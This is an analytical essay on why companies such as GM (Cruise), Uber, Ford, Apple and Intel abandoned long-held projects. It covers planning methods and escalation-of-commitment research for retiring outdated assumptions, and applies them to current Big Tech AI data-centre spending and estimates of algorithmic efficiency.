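In 2016 GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up with fewer than 50 employees. Shontell (2026), in *GM's Mary Barra says the EV transition is still the destination*, values the deal at roughly $1 billion. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, expected the cars to be on the road in 2019, but that July Cruise postponed its launch, saying it needed more testing. GM carried on, and for a while that looked sensible, as Cruise became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. GM had planned for Cruise to earn $1 billion a year by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

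On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her. Its software then mistook the accident for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. California's utilities commission alleged that Cruise covered up details of the crash for more than two weeks. The state suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise grounded its whole fleet. By mid-December its founder, Kyle Vogt, had resigned and the company had cut a quarter of its staff.

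The collision does not show that the vision had failed. Engineers could correct the software, and Waymo went on carrying passengers in the same city. The state fined Cruise $112,000 (Liedtke, 2024). Losing the permits cost far more, because Cruise had to pay its engineers for another year with almost no fares. That came to $1.3 billion in 2024, according to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024).

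For more than a year, GM's executives kept telling the public that Cruise's cars would soon be back and that GM was committed to Cruise. In June 2024 they hired a new chief executive for Cruise, Marc Whitten. Outsiders could learn little from these assurances, because a company that is recruiting engineers and negotiating with regulators can hardly announce that it may close. They could learn more from GM's spending. In July the company shelved the Origin, a Cruise shuttle with no steering wheel, and planned to use ordinary Chevrolet Bolts instead.

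On 10 December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxis, citing growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the service (GM, 2024). It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, at least three-quarters of what Cruise had cost in 2024. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since the purchase, but the accounting charge for stopping was only $0.5 billion (GM, 2025). In the following months GM cut nearly half of Cruise's remaining staff, according to CBT News, and Whitten left after seven months in the job.

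GM gave up the taxi fleet and the fares it had expected to earn. Cruise had started with Level 4 driving on city streets, whereas GM now planned to start with driver assistance on highways and extend it. GM still aimed to sell fully autonomous cars to private owners. On the day of the announcement, Barra told analysts that the combined engineering teams would pursue both Level 3 and Level 4, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

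### What GM has promised and delivered since

Since giving up on robotaxis, GM has so far delivered more of a product it already sold, Super Cruise. This Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. Customers were driving about 10 million miles a month with it when GM dropped robotaxis. Their total reached 700 million miles by October 2025 (GM, 2025) and 1.2 billion a year later (EconoTimes, 2026), an average of about 40 million miles a month over that year.

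GM's main promise is a car whose driver can look away from the road on the highway. In October 2025 it announced the feature for 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. It began supervised tests on public highways in California and Michigan in March 2026, and planned to put more than 200 development vehicles on the road (GM, 2026). In October 2026 it extended the plan to petrol SUVs and pickups, but gave no date. Paul Waatti, an industry analyst at AutoPacific, told Feder (2026), in *GM Just Laid Out Its Entire Future*, that GM has historically struggled with execution.

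*From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that several carmakers elsewhere sold eyes-off systems in small numbers and then withdrew them, and that no passenger car now in production has one. GM also needs approval state by state for its eyes-off feature, so nobody yet knows where owners will be able to use it in 2028.

In January 2025 GM expected Super Cruise to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years, according to Fortune (2025). The target for 2026 is about $400 million, and revenue in the third quarter was about 60 per cent higher than a year earlier. Three more years of growth at that rate would give about $1.6 billion in 2029. That is short of the $2 billion, but not far short, and it excludes any income from eyes-off driving.

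GM CEO Mary Barra has stopped giving dates for full autonomy. "I'm done making predictions," she told Fortune in *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars* (2026). GM still aims for full autonomy, but its new plan is narrower than the old one and has a nearer date.

### Uber, Ford and Apple

Uber began developing driverless cars because Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, thought the company's survival depended on them. A rival with no drivers to pay could undercut Uber everywhere. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Mathews writes that Uber never regained trust after the crash and sold its driverless-car unit two years later as it tried to become profitable.

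Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, sold Uber's self-driving unit in December 2020 to Aurora, a company run by Chris Urmson, formerly of Google. The technology news site The Information had put Uber's spending on the project at $2.5 billion. Uber received no cash for the unit and invested another $400 million in the deal, which gave it about a quarter of Aurora.

Uber still wants to offer driverless taxis but no longer assumes it has to build them. In 2025 it began offering Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta. Former CEO Travis Kalanick's fear that a driverless-car company would displace Uber could still come true, though, because Waymo takes bookings through its own app in other cities and may one day decide it doesn't need Uber.

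Ford closed Argo in October 2022, three and a half years after Jim Hackett admitted in April 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. The delay had some benefits for Ford. Volkswagen's investment paid for part of the work, and Volkswagen agreed to buy $500 million of Ford's Argo shares. In 2023 Ford moved about 550 former Argo employees into a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, to work on eyes-off highway driving, which Ford now plans to sell in 2028, the same year as GM.

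Apple never announced its car, so outsiders know about the project mainly through reporters, above all Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. Work began in 2014, and at one stage Apple planned a car with no steering wheel. By late 2022 it had scaled the plan back to a car that drove itself only on highways. By January 2024 it was planning a car with driver assistance much like Tesla's, to be released in 2028 at the earliest. A month later two executives told nearly 2,000 staff that the project was over, and many of them moved to generative AI. The New York Times reported that the project cost more than $10 billion, about what GM spent on Cruise.

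Each reduction made Apple's car easier to build and gave people less reason to buy one. By the end Apple was planning an expensive electric car with features that other companies already sold, and it dropped all four parts of the vision at once. Secrecy made this easier, because Apple had taken no deposits and had no promise to retract. Its share price barely moved.

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi launched its first car, which had ordinary driver assistance, in March 2024, a month after Apple gave up on building one. The division that makes it earned its first quarterly operating profit in late 2025. Evidently, a phone company could make money from cars without solving self-driving, at least in China. However, Xiaomi had cheap local suppliers and, unlike Apple, had not spent ten years planning a more ambitious car.

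### Intel and memory chips

Intel started in 1968 as a memory company. Its main early product was DRAM, the chips that hold what a computer is working on. Burgelman's *Fading Memories* (1994) reports that Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from about 83 per cent in 1974 to little more than 1 per cent in 1984, as Japanese manufacturers made better chips more cheaply. Intel's leaders did not decide to leave the DRAM market until 1985. By then, the company had already moved most of the way out of it by following a rule for running its factories.

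Chip factories process silicon in discs called wafers, and Intel had fewer wafers than its product managers wanted. Planners allocated them according to the profit each product would earn per wafer. If one wafer yields 200 memory chips that each earn $1, and another yields 100 processors that each earn $8, the memory wafer is worth $200 and the processor wafer $800. The planners therefore fill the processor orders first and give memory whatever is left. If the price of memory then falls, its share shrinks again at the next planning round. Memory's share can keep shrinking this way without anyone deciding that Intel should stop making memory.

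Executives allocated research money themselves, however, and by Burgelman's account they still gave memory about a third of it when memory brought in roughly a twentieth of revenue. They did so because they believed that Intel perfected its manufacturing methods on memory chips before using them on everything else, and that customers wanted to buy a full range from one supplier. Both beliefs are premises in the sense used for Ford, and by the mid-1980s neither held.

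Andrew Grove's 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive* describes how Intel left the memory business. Grove, who was Intel's president at the time of the decision, asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board replaced them both. Moore said he would get Intel out of memory, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. When Intel told its customers, most had been expecting it. Intel lost more than $170 million in 1986, partly because the whole chip industry was in a slump, and then made large profits from processors.

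Grove's question let two men who had built the business judge it as a successor would, without either of them losing his job. But Burgelman, who later taught a course with Grove, interviewed Intel's managers after they knew the decision had turned out well. Intel is also only one company, and it already owned a better business to move into.

GM had nothing like Intel's wafer rule. Cruise was a separate company with its own budget, so no planner had to choose each month between robotaxis and pickup trucks. Such a rule would have denied Cruise funding from the start, because a product with no sales earns nothing, and it would have done the same to Waymo. The rule can move money out of a declining business, but it gives no way to tell which young projects will pay off.

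| Company | What led to the exit | Who ended it | Cost | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1985 | Falling prices and a shrinking share of factory space | Moore and Grove, who had built the business | About a third of research spending near the end | Memory chips | Chip manufacturing, now for processors |
| Uber, 2020 | A fatal crash, then pressure to make a profit | Khosrowshahi, who inherited the project | About $2.5 billion | Building its own technology | Driverless taxis in its app |
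| Ford, 2022 | No new investors for Argo | Farley, who inherited the project | $2.7 billion write-down | The jump to Level 4 and the taxi fleet | Driverless cars as a distant goal |
| Apple, 2024 | Repeated cuts to the plan | Apple's top executives | More than $10 billion | All four parts | Staff, many moved to AI |
| GM, 2024 | Lost permits, rising cost, competition | Barra, who had bought Cruise | More than $10 billion | The taxi fleet and its fares | Self-driving cars for private owners |

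None of these companies abandoned its vision because of a missed deadline. GM missed its 2019 launch date and continued for five more years. The three companies that ran robotaxi programmes gave them up when they could no longer share the cost. Uber was losing money, Argo had run out of willing investors, and GM had bought out its largest partner, SoftBank, in 2022 and owned about 90 per cent of Cruise by the end. The cases of Barra, Moore and Grove also show that a company can abandon a leader's project without replacing the leader, although the escalation experiments might suggest otherwise.

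### Whether GM left too early

Waymo kept its funding, and in February 2026 investors valued it at $126 billion, more than twice what GM was worth when it gave up on robotaxis. Vogt responded to GM's announcement by saying that "GM are a bunch of dummies". Driverless taxis arrived late, but Waymo had the money to wait. GM also expects to end up in much the same place through personal cars, which its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, believes will gradually become able to cover the same territory as robotaxis. "Ultimately, the two converge," Anderson said, as Popa (2026) reports in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*.

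GM's best argument is the cost. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo is losing money at a rate of about $8 billion a year, while GM's net income for 2024, reduced by one-off charges, was $6.0 billion. The division has other businesses, and GM might have run a smaller service for less. But GM would have been trying to catch a richer rival while spending a fraction as much.

Competition was a weaker argument at the time because, as Mathews noted, Cruise really had only one major competitor, Waymo. The argument is stronger now that Tesla's robotaxi fleet has grown quickly and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox also carries passengers.

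Barra gave a further reason in September 2026, telling Fortune that "we were a generation behind on technology". She had not mentioned this in the 2024 announcement, where she called Cruise "an early innovator in autonomy". Neither statement settles whether Cruise's technology was behind, because she wanted to keep the engineers in 2024 and had a decision to justify by 2026.

The outside evidence is mixed. Cruise confirmed in November 2023 that its cars called for human help every four or five miles, while Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance about once every 200 miles in 2026. But Waymo had three more years to improve, and the two companies may not have counted the same events. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet and that the question was when it would make a profit. If he was right, Cruise's technical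 approach still worked.

Whether GM was right to stop funding Cruise depends on how much catching up would have cost. As a rough calculation, suppose that after five more years of funding Cruise might have been worth $63 billion, half of Waymo's value in 2026. At the 2024 rate of $1.3 billion a year, those five years would have cost $6.5 billion, so GM needed only about a 10 per cent chance of success to break even. If catching up took $5 billion a year, the cost would have been $25 billion and GM would have needed about a 40 per cent chance. Ten per cent seems reasonable for a company that had already run a paid service in San Francisco, but 40 per cent is a lot to expect of one with a grounded fleet and no permits. If Barra is right that Cruise was a generation behind, the higher figure is closer, and GM was probably right to stop.

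Leaving the robotaxi business also had drawbacks for GM. By August 2025, months after the layoffs, it was trying to rehire former Cruise employees, according to CBT News. GM has reused Cruise's data from more than 5 million driverless miles, but most of what Cruise learned was about city streets, which GM now plans to address after highways.

Uber's exit was arguably better designed than GM's. Uber stopped paying for development but kept a share in a company that continued it, and it can sell rides in other companies' cars. GM kept the engineers and the software but no stake in anyone's robotaxi business. Such a stake would have been hard to get, since few buyers want a taxi service without permits. IBM, by contrast, could sell Watson Health's data business because hospitals were already paying for it. If robotaxis become very profitable in the next few years, Uber will earn something from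 them, while GM will have to wait until its own cars can do the same work.

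## Methods for finding and retiring old assumptions

Ford, GM and Apple each kept paying for driverless cars for years after the first evidence that their plans were in trouble. Planners have several methods for shortening that delay. With Assumption-Based Planning, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, they check the premises of a finished plan. With discovery-driven planning, they start from the profit they need and work back to what must be true. They can also set the plan aside and look up how similar projects turned out. This section applies all three methods to a hypothetical carmaker that decides in February 2017, much as Ford did, to have a commercial fleet of robotaxis in service by the end of 2021.

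### Assumption-Based Planning

The method has five steps, which Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe as follows:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan rests. Few organisations write these down, so planners have to read documents, interview people and watch how the organisation works.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change a lot without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false.
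3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold (or to fail, if that would be better).
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last two steps with a dinner date. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. For the robotaxi plan, working with a city on its traffic rules would be shaping. Designing the factory to build ordinary cars as well would be hedging, because the factory would keep most of its value if the robotaxis never arrived.

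To find assumptions that planners have overlooked, Dewar suggests giving outsiders the planners' list and telling them it contains every important assumption the planners could think of, since people enjoy adding what others have missed. An outsider reading Ford's 2017 list of risks could well have added the missing risk that the software might not learn to drive.

To find events that might break an assumption, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. They had to work out what the Army was now for by asking only ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought mattered most, such as whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce sanctions. If the exercise produces too many vulnerable assumptions, planners can rank them by importance and probability. Dewar and colleagues advise against cutting the list too early,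 because planners would once have cut a possibility like the end of the Soviet threat in Europe.

Good signposts are clear and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found such signposts much easier to identify for weapons than for politics. Rivals demonstrate a new weapon in public, and the usual gap between demonstration and use gives a rough timetable. But even if the UN intervened in three of the next four conflicts, that would not clearly show that it had replaced the United States as the world's policeman.

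The best example comes from the oil company Shell, as described in a book by its former planner Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The platform would pay off only if gas stayed expensive, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 per cent of the region's oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners reasoned that the limit might end if a reformer took power in Moscow, so they listed possible reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist named Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Agenbegyan his chief economic adviser, years before the limit looked likely to end.

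The evidence that the method works is mostly stories told by people who took part. Dewar, for example, describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the American boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised to hear this, and the market turned before the company had finished considering a downturn. Dewar and colleagues admit that a planning method cannot be proved to work in the short term, because nobody runs a competing plan alongside the first. They judge it by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because people can like a method that does not change their decisions.

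### Signposts for the robotaxi plan

The table lists five premises of the 2017 plan and a signpost for each. A signpost is triggered when its event happens or its deadline passes. The dates are based on what happened to Ford, Argo and their rivals.

| Premise | Signpost | When it would have fired |
|---|---|---|
| States will let testing continue after a serious crash | A state suspends a developer after a death | March 2018, when Arizona suspended Uber |
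| The first service will cover most of a large city | Managers cut the launch area to a few districts | April 2019, when Ford's chief executive said the first service would be narrow and "geo-fenced" |
| The software can drive without a person two years before launch | At the end of 2019, every test car still has a safety driver | 31 December 2019; Argo first took the driver out in May 2022 |
| A ride will cost less than one in a taxi with a driver | At the end of 2020, no driverless pilot has shown this | 31 December 2020 |
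| The fleet will earn more than the same money spent on driver assistance | Two years pass without a new investor putting in cash | June 2022, two years after Volkswagen's deal closed |

Four of the five signposts would have been triggered at least 21 months before Ford closed Argo in October 2022. Ford wouldn't necessarily have been right to stop at the first one. Missing the software deadline would only have made the vision late, and Volkswagen's agreement to invest, three months after Ford narrowed the service, was a good reason to continue. The cost signpost is the earliest that bears directly on the payoff. A missing figure triggers it, and managers would object that they had not yet had a chance to run a pilot. But if a missing figure didn't count, the premise couldn't fail until the company had spent the money.

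The Arizona signpost was a false alarm. The state suspended only Uber, and Waymo opened its driverless service there two and a half years later. A state suspending every developer would have been a better signpost, but that is much easier to see when writing this table in 2026, knowing where the trouble came from. A team in 2017 could easily have spent its effort watching for hackers.

At least three of the table's five signposts would also have been triggered for Waymo, which investors valued at $126 billion in 2026. The Arizona suspension would have counted against it, its first driverless service covered only part of the Phoenix area, and it raised no outside money between June 2021 and October 2024. Stopping a project automatically whenever a signpost is triggered would therefore have been a mistake, at least with these signposts. Only the software signpost clearly separates the two companies,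 since Waymo had given a ride with nobody at the wheel in 2015.

Managers can also redefine a signpost when it becomes inconvenient. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. "Nobody at the wheel" was literally true, so a company that had worded its signpost that way could have declared success. To guard against this, a company can agree the exact wording at the start and let someone outside the project judge whether the signpost has been met. Dewar and colleagues recommend that other organisations monitor some of the signposts, though mainly because those organisations have better information.

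Rigid wording also causes problems, as with the Arizona signpost, which deserved rewriting. A company can allow changes but record the date and reason for each one. One revision in four years is probably a correction. If managers loosen the wording every time a deadline approaches, the record will show it, much as a slip rate shows that dates keep moving.

### Working back from the required profit

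In an ordinary business plan, managers forecast sales, subtract costs and find that the project makes money. McGrath and MacMillan's 1995 Harvard Business Review article, *Discovery-Driven Planning*, begins with companies that lost heavily in unfamiliar businesses. Disney's European theme park had lost more than $1 billion by 1994, and Federal Express spent $600 million on a fax service before dropping it. McGrath and MacMillan propose writing the income statement backwards instead, starting with the profit that would make the project worthwhile and working out the sales and costs that would produce it.

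For the robotaxi plan, suppose the carmaker wants $100 million a year in profit. At a profit margin of 10 per cent, it needs $1 billion in fares, the amount GM planned for Cruise by 2025, and can spend at most $900 million. At $15 a ride, $1 billion is about 67 million rides a year. If each car gives 20 rides a day, or 7,300 a year, the company needs about 9,100 cars. Each car can cost at most $99,000 a year, including cleaning, charging, insurance, remote staff and a share of all the engineering.

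Those figures would have been useful in 2017, before anyone knew how the technology would turn out. A launch in 2021 with a few hundred cars could not have produced the profit, so the plan had to include a second, much larger stage that Ford's announcement didn't describe. Even in late 2026, Waymo had only about 4,000 cars, each giving roughly 18 rides a day. Engineering costs were the other problem. Cruise cost GM $1.3 billion in 2024, more than the plan allows for all expenses, while carrying almost no paying passengers.

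The next step is to list the assumptions that the numbers depend on. Rita McGrath recommends putting those that could kill the project near the top, along with those that are cheap to test. The carmaker could check the $15 fare and the 20 rides a day within months, using ordinary cars with drivers. Ford ran a test of this kind in August 2017 to find out whether customers would walk out to the kerb to collect their food. It delivered Domino's pizzas in Ann Arbor in a car that looked driverless but had an engineer at the wheel.

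Managers then divide the project into stages and release money for each one only if what they learned from the previous one justifies it, according to *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives* (2009), a review of McGrath and MacMillan's later book. Under this rule, Argo could not have received its next payment just by meeting its hiring target.

The losses at Disney and Federal Express show that ordinary planning can go badly wrong, but not that this method would have prevented them. The 1995 article illustrates the method with one detailed case, the Japanese company Kao's entry into floppy disks, but does not compare it with companies that planned in the usual way. *Putting Discovery-Driven Planning to Work* (Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan, 2008) recommends the method mainly for highly uncertain projects. These often fail whatever method their managers use, so the method's effect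 is hard to measure.

Staged funding can also cut off a project that is profitable only at large scale. Suppose engineering and mapping cost $300 million a year however many cars are on the road. That comes to about $820 a ride with 50 cars and about $4.50 with 9,100. A company that requires a pilot to make money before it funds the fleet will reject every robotaxi project, including those that would succeed. Google, and later its parent company Alphabet, funded Waymo for more than 11 years before the public could hail a driverless car.

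The carmaker can avoid most of this problem by testing only figures that don't depend on scale, such as the cost of cleaning a car, the share of miles it drives empty and how often it needs help. It still has to guess how far engineering costs will rise as the service reaches new cities, because a small pilot can't measure that, and it may be the most expensive unknown for robotaxis.

### Forecasting from similar projects

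In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was part of a team writing a school textbook in Israel. Its members estimated that they would finish in about two years, but the book took eight. After they made the estimate, Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had not thought of this when making his own estimate, which was also about two years.

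Kahneman called the team's estimate the inside view because it started from the details of the project, and he called the record of other teams the outside view. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects similar finished projects, works out how far each one exceeded its budget, and adds enough to the new budget to cover most of those overruns.

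In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated for Britain's transport department how much planners should add to their cost estimates. Based on 46 past rail projects, a rail planner willing to accept an even chance of overspending should add 40 per cent, and one who wants only a one-in-five chance should add 57 per cent. Consultants soon applied the 57 per cent correction to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, which raised its basic estimate from £255 million to £400 million. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) tested the approach on data from real projects and found that it predicted both cost and duration better than the usual methods.

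The robotaxi plan is harder to check this way because there was hardly any record of similar projects in 2017. The rail correction would have raised Ford's $1 billion to $1.57 billion, but GM eventually spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The closest comparison was Google's project, which was already eight years old and had no public service. Argo started in late 2016, so even if it had needed only eight years, its service would not have opened until late 2024. One project is thin evidence, but it pointed to a date three years later than the plan's.

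Waymo took nearly 12 years from its founding to open driverless rides to the public, Amazon's Zoox took about 11, and Cruise took between eight and nine. Uber's project and Argo never opened theirs to the public. A robotaxi company founded in 2026 might be faster, because computers are better and much of the knowledge is public, but it would need a good argument for promising a service in four years.

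Supporters of a new technology can always say that old cases don't apply to it, and sometimes they are right. They can also choose a more flattering comparison. In 2017 an optimist about robotaxis could have pointed to Uber's app, which spread from one city to more than 200 in about four years. But Uber relied on existing cars and drivers, whereas a robotaxi company has to supply both. A planner can guard against a convenient choice by calculating the date from several classes of past cases. If Google's project suggests 2024 or later and Uber's app suggests 2021, the plan should not commit money that only the earlier date would justify.

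### Experiments on getting people to stop

Managers can use all these methods to learn when a premise is failing, but they may carry on anyway, as Staw's 1976 experiment suggested. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways to make people stop. Three reduced investment after bad results: making people set minimum targets in advance and agree to change policy if they missed them, making failure less threatening to the person deciding, and telling people that others would evaluate how they made the decision. Evaluating them on the outcome instead made them invest more, and listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option didn't help.

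FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the finding about evaluation, and it failed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) copied the original materials as closely as they could, then tried again with more participants and stronger instructions, and found no effect either time. They did not test the minimum targets.

Many of the participants in such experiments are students, but Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, used senior executives, who had to decide whether to keep selling a failing product. Giving them better information or letting them set their own stopping rule at launch did little. A stopping rule that somebody else had fixed in advance worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision was slightly more effective still. Neither removed the bias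 toward keeping the product completely.

Even a fixed rule can backfire. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave MBA students a case about a new car part whose market share had just fallen below a fixed minimum. Some students had approved the launch and others had inherited the product. Half of each group knew about the minimum. The table shows how many chose to continue with the product.

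| Experiment | Who decided | No minimum set | Minimum set and narrowly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 23.75%, minimum 25% | The person who launched it | 67% | 77% |
| Share of 23.75%, minimum 25% | A new person | 36% | 69% |
| Share of 9.5%, minimum 10% | The person who launched it | 60% | 65% |
| Share of 9.5%, minimum 10% | A new person | 25% | 56% |

New decision-makers were much more willing to stop, but the minimum removed most of that advantage. Liang explains that students compared the result with the minimum, which the project had nearly reached, instead of with the company's real target. In the second experiment, some students were given a rule to end the project if its share fell below 10 per cent, and most of them broke it. So a rule does little good if the people it is meant to restrain can choose whether to apply it. Companies may not have such rules at all. Liang cites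 a 2014 study of product teams in which none reported using them.

Replacing the person who made a decision may not end the commitment to it. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) found that people persisted because they gave too much weight to their early optimism, whether or not they had made the first decision. *Vicarious entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) found that successors who felt connected to the first decision-maker also invested more in that person's failing choice. According to Kellogg School of Management (2009), even a shared birthday could create enough of a connection. Ford's Jim Hackett, who inherited Argo and kept it, had much stronger links than that to the people around the project.

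Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found a case where the original decision maker did better than a newcomer. They presented the first investment as an option, which gave the right but not the duty to continue later, and named events that would matter to the later choice. When one of those events went badly, people who had made the first decision took it more seriously than newcomers did and were less likely to continue. This supports naming such events, or signposts, at the time of the first investment, with the person who makes it present.

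Giving decision-makers a list or diagram of relevant factors may slightly reduce how much they invest in a failing strategy. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix had students act as directors of a supermarket chain whose discount strategy was failing. Students without an aid invested another €624,000 on average, out of a possible €1 million. Those given a list of factors for the company to monitor invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how such factors affect one another invested €433,000. The differences between the three groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the diagram was not clearly better than the list.

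Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who spent half an hour reading an invented case. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) notes that few of the experiments had real consequences. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little sign of the bias in seven comparisons with 365 people. A real manager has a career at stake, which could make the bias stronger, but also has years to learn about the product and colleagues who can object, which could weaken it.

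Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested fixed rules and new decision-makers as separate remedies, but a company could combine them. Funding would end automatically when a signpost event occurred, and only someone with no tie to the project could restore it. Under this arrangement, Waymo would have had to justify its funding at least three times. Each time, it could have shown the reviewer a car that had already carried passengers with nobody at the wheel. Argo had no such car until May 2022.

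## Old assumptions in today's AI investment plans

Ford's 2017 plan for driverless cars committed $1 billion. By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judging whether these plans are outdated requires asking the same three questions as for Ford's plan: which premise failed, when that was knowable, and what spending still depends on it. Their size and their resemblance to earlier enthusiasms don't make them outdated.

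Six premises matter most. Two of them come from strategies that companies wrote in 2023, and these underestimated AI.

| Premise | What depends on it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A given ability needs a fixed amount of computing | Estimates of training cost, legal thresholds | Failed |
| The world will want much more computing | Data-centre building | Holding |
| Customers will pay enough to cover the cost | Leases and bonds | Untested |
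| An AI chip stays useful for about six years | Reported profits | Untested for the newest chips |
| AI will stay too weak for skilled work | Business strategies from 2023 | Failed |
| A company must train its own model | Business strategies from 2023 | Failed for most companies |

Some executives also justify the spending with visions of general intelligence, which are too vague to sort this way.

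### What the companies have committed

The Bloomberg total includes $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. Some of the money is for other things, such as content deals.

Other estimates count these obligations differently. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that seven companies, including the chip designer Nvidia, have about $3 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets, plus $770 billion of debts and leases on them. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the Bank of England put the cloud companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including guarantees and backup loans.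 These totals largely cover the same obligations, so adding them together would count many of those obligations more than once.

Technology companies used to pay for data centres out of profits. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the four biggest cloud companies' capital spending was heading for almost $700 billion in 2026, up from just over $200 billion in 2024. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and the industry is borrowing the difference. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) cites a Bank of England estimate that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds that financially strong companies will issue.

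The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, for example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company then reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The arrangement can be sensible if outside customers arrive later, but until then the sales reflect only the investor's own expectations. The Bank is concerned that such links make trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also credits AI investment with supporting global growth.

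A company that signs a 30-year lease is planning further ahead than any carmaker's forecast for driverless cars. If chips last six years, the building will hold five generations of them before the lease ends. The company doesn't need to predict what those chips will do, because a building with a large power connection can also hold ordinary cloud computers, just as a Ford plant can build ordinary cars. The lease depends on AI only to the extent that the company pays extra rent for a building that is much larger, or in a worse place, than its other business would need.

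On the third question, these commitments fall between sunk costs and money that managers are free to withhold. The companies have signed contracts but have not paid yet. They can sublet a building, pay to leave a contract, or decline to sign new ones.

### How much computing a given ability needs

Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Developers keep reducing the number needed for a given level of ability, through better data, better network designs and better methods for the later stages of training. In 2023 it was common to treat that number as fixed, so that matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would always take about 10²⁶ operations.

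*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a target that seemed to need 10²⁷ operations would need about 2.8 × 10²⁵ two years later, a 36-fold drop.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ a lot. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, cites an earlier paper by Ho and others that found a threefold yearly gain between 2012 and 2023. That paper looked mainly at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 includes the later stages and is a 16- to 60-fold yearly gain.

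| Yearly gain | Operations needed two years later for a 10²⁷ target |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²³ |

The highest and lowest results are 400 times apart, partly because the estimates measure different things. MIRI looked at the cheapest model to match each level of ability, which often comes from a developer who is catching up. Such a developer already knows the goal is reachable and can train on a leading model's answers. Investors should therefore use a lower rate to estimate the cost of reaching a level of ability first, while regulators should use a higher one to estimate how soon many others will follow.

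On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing these models needed, and he credited better algorithms for much of the recent improvement.

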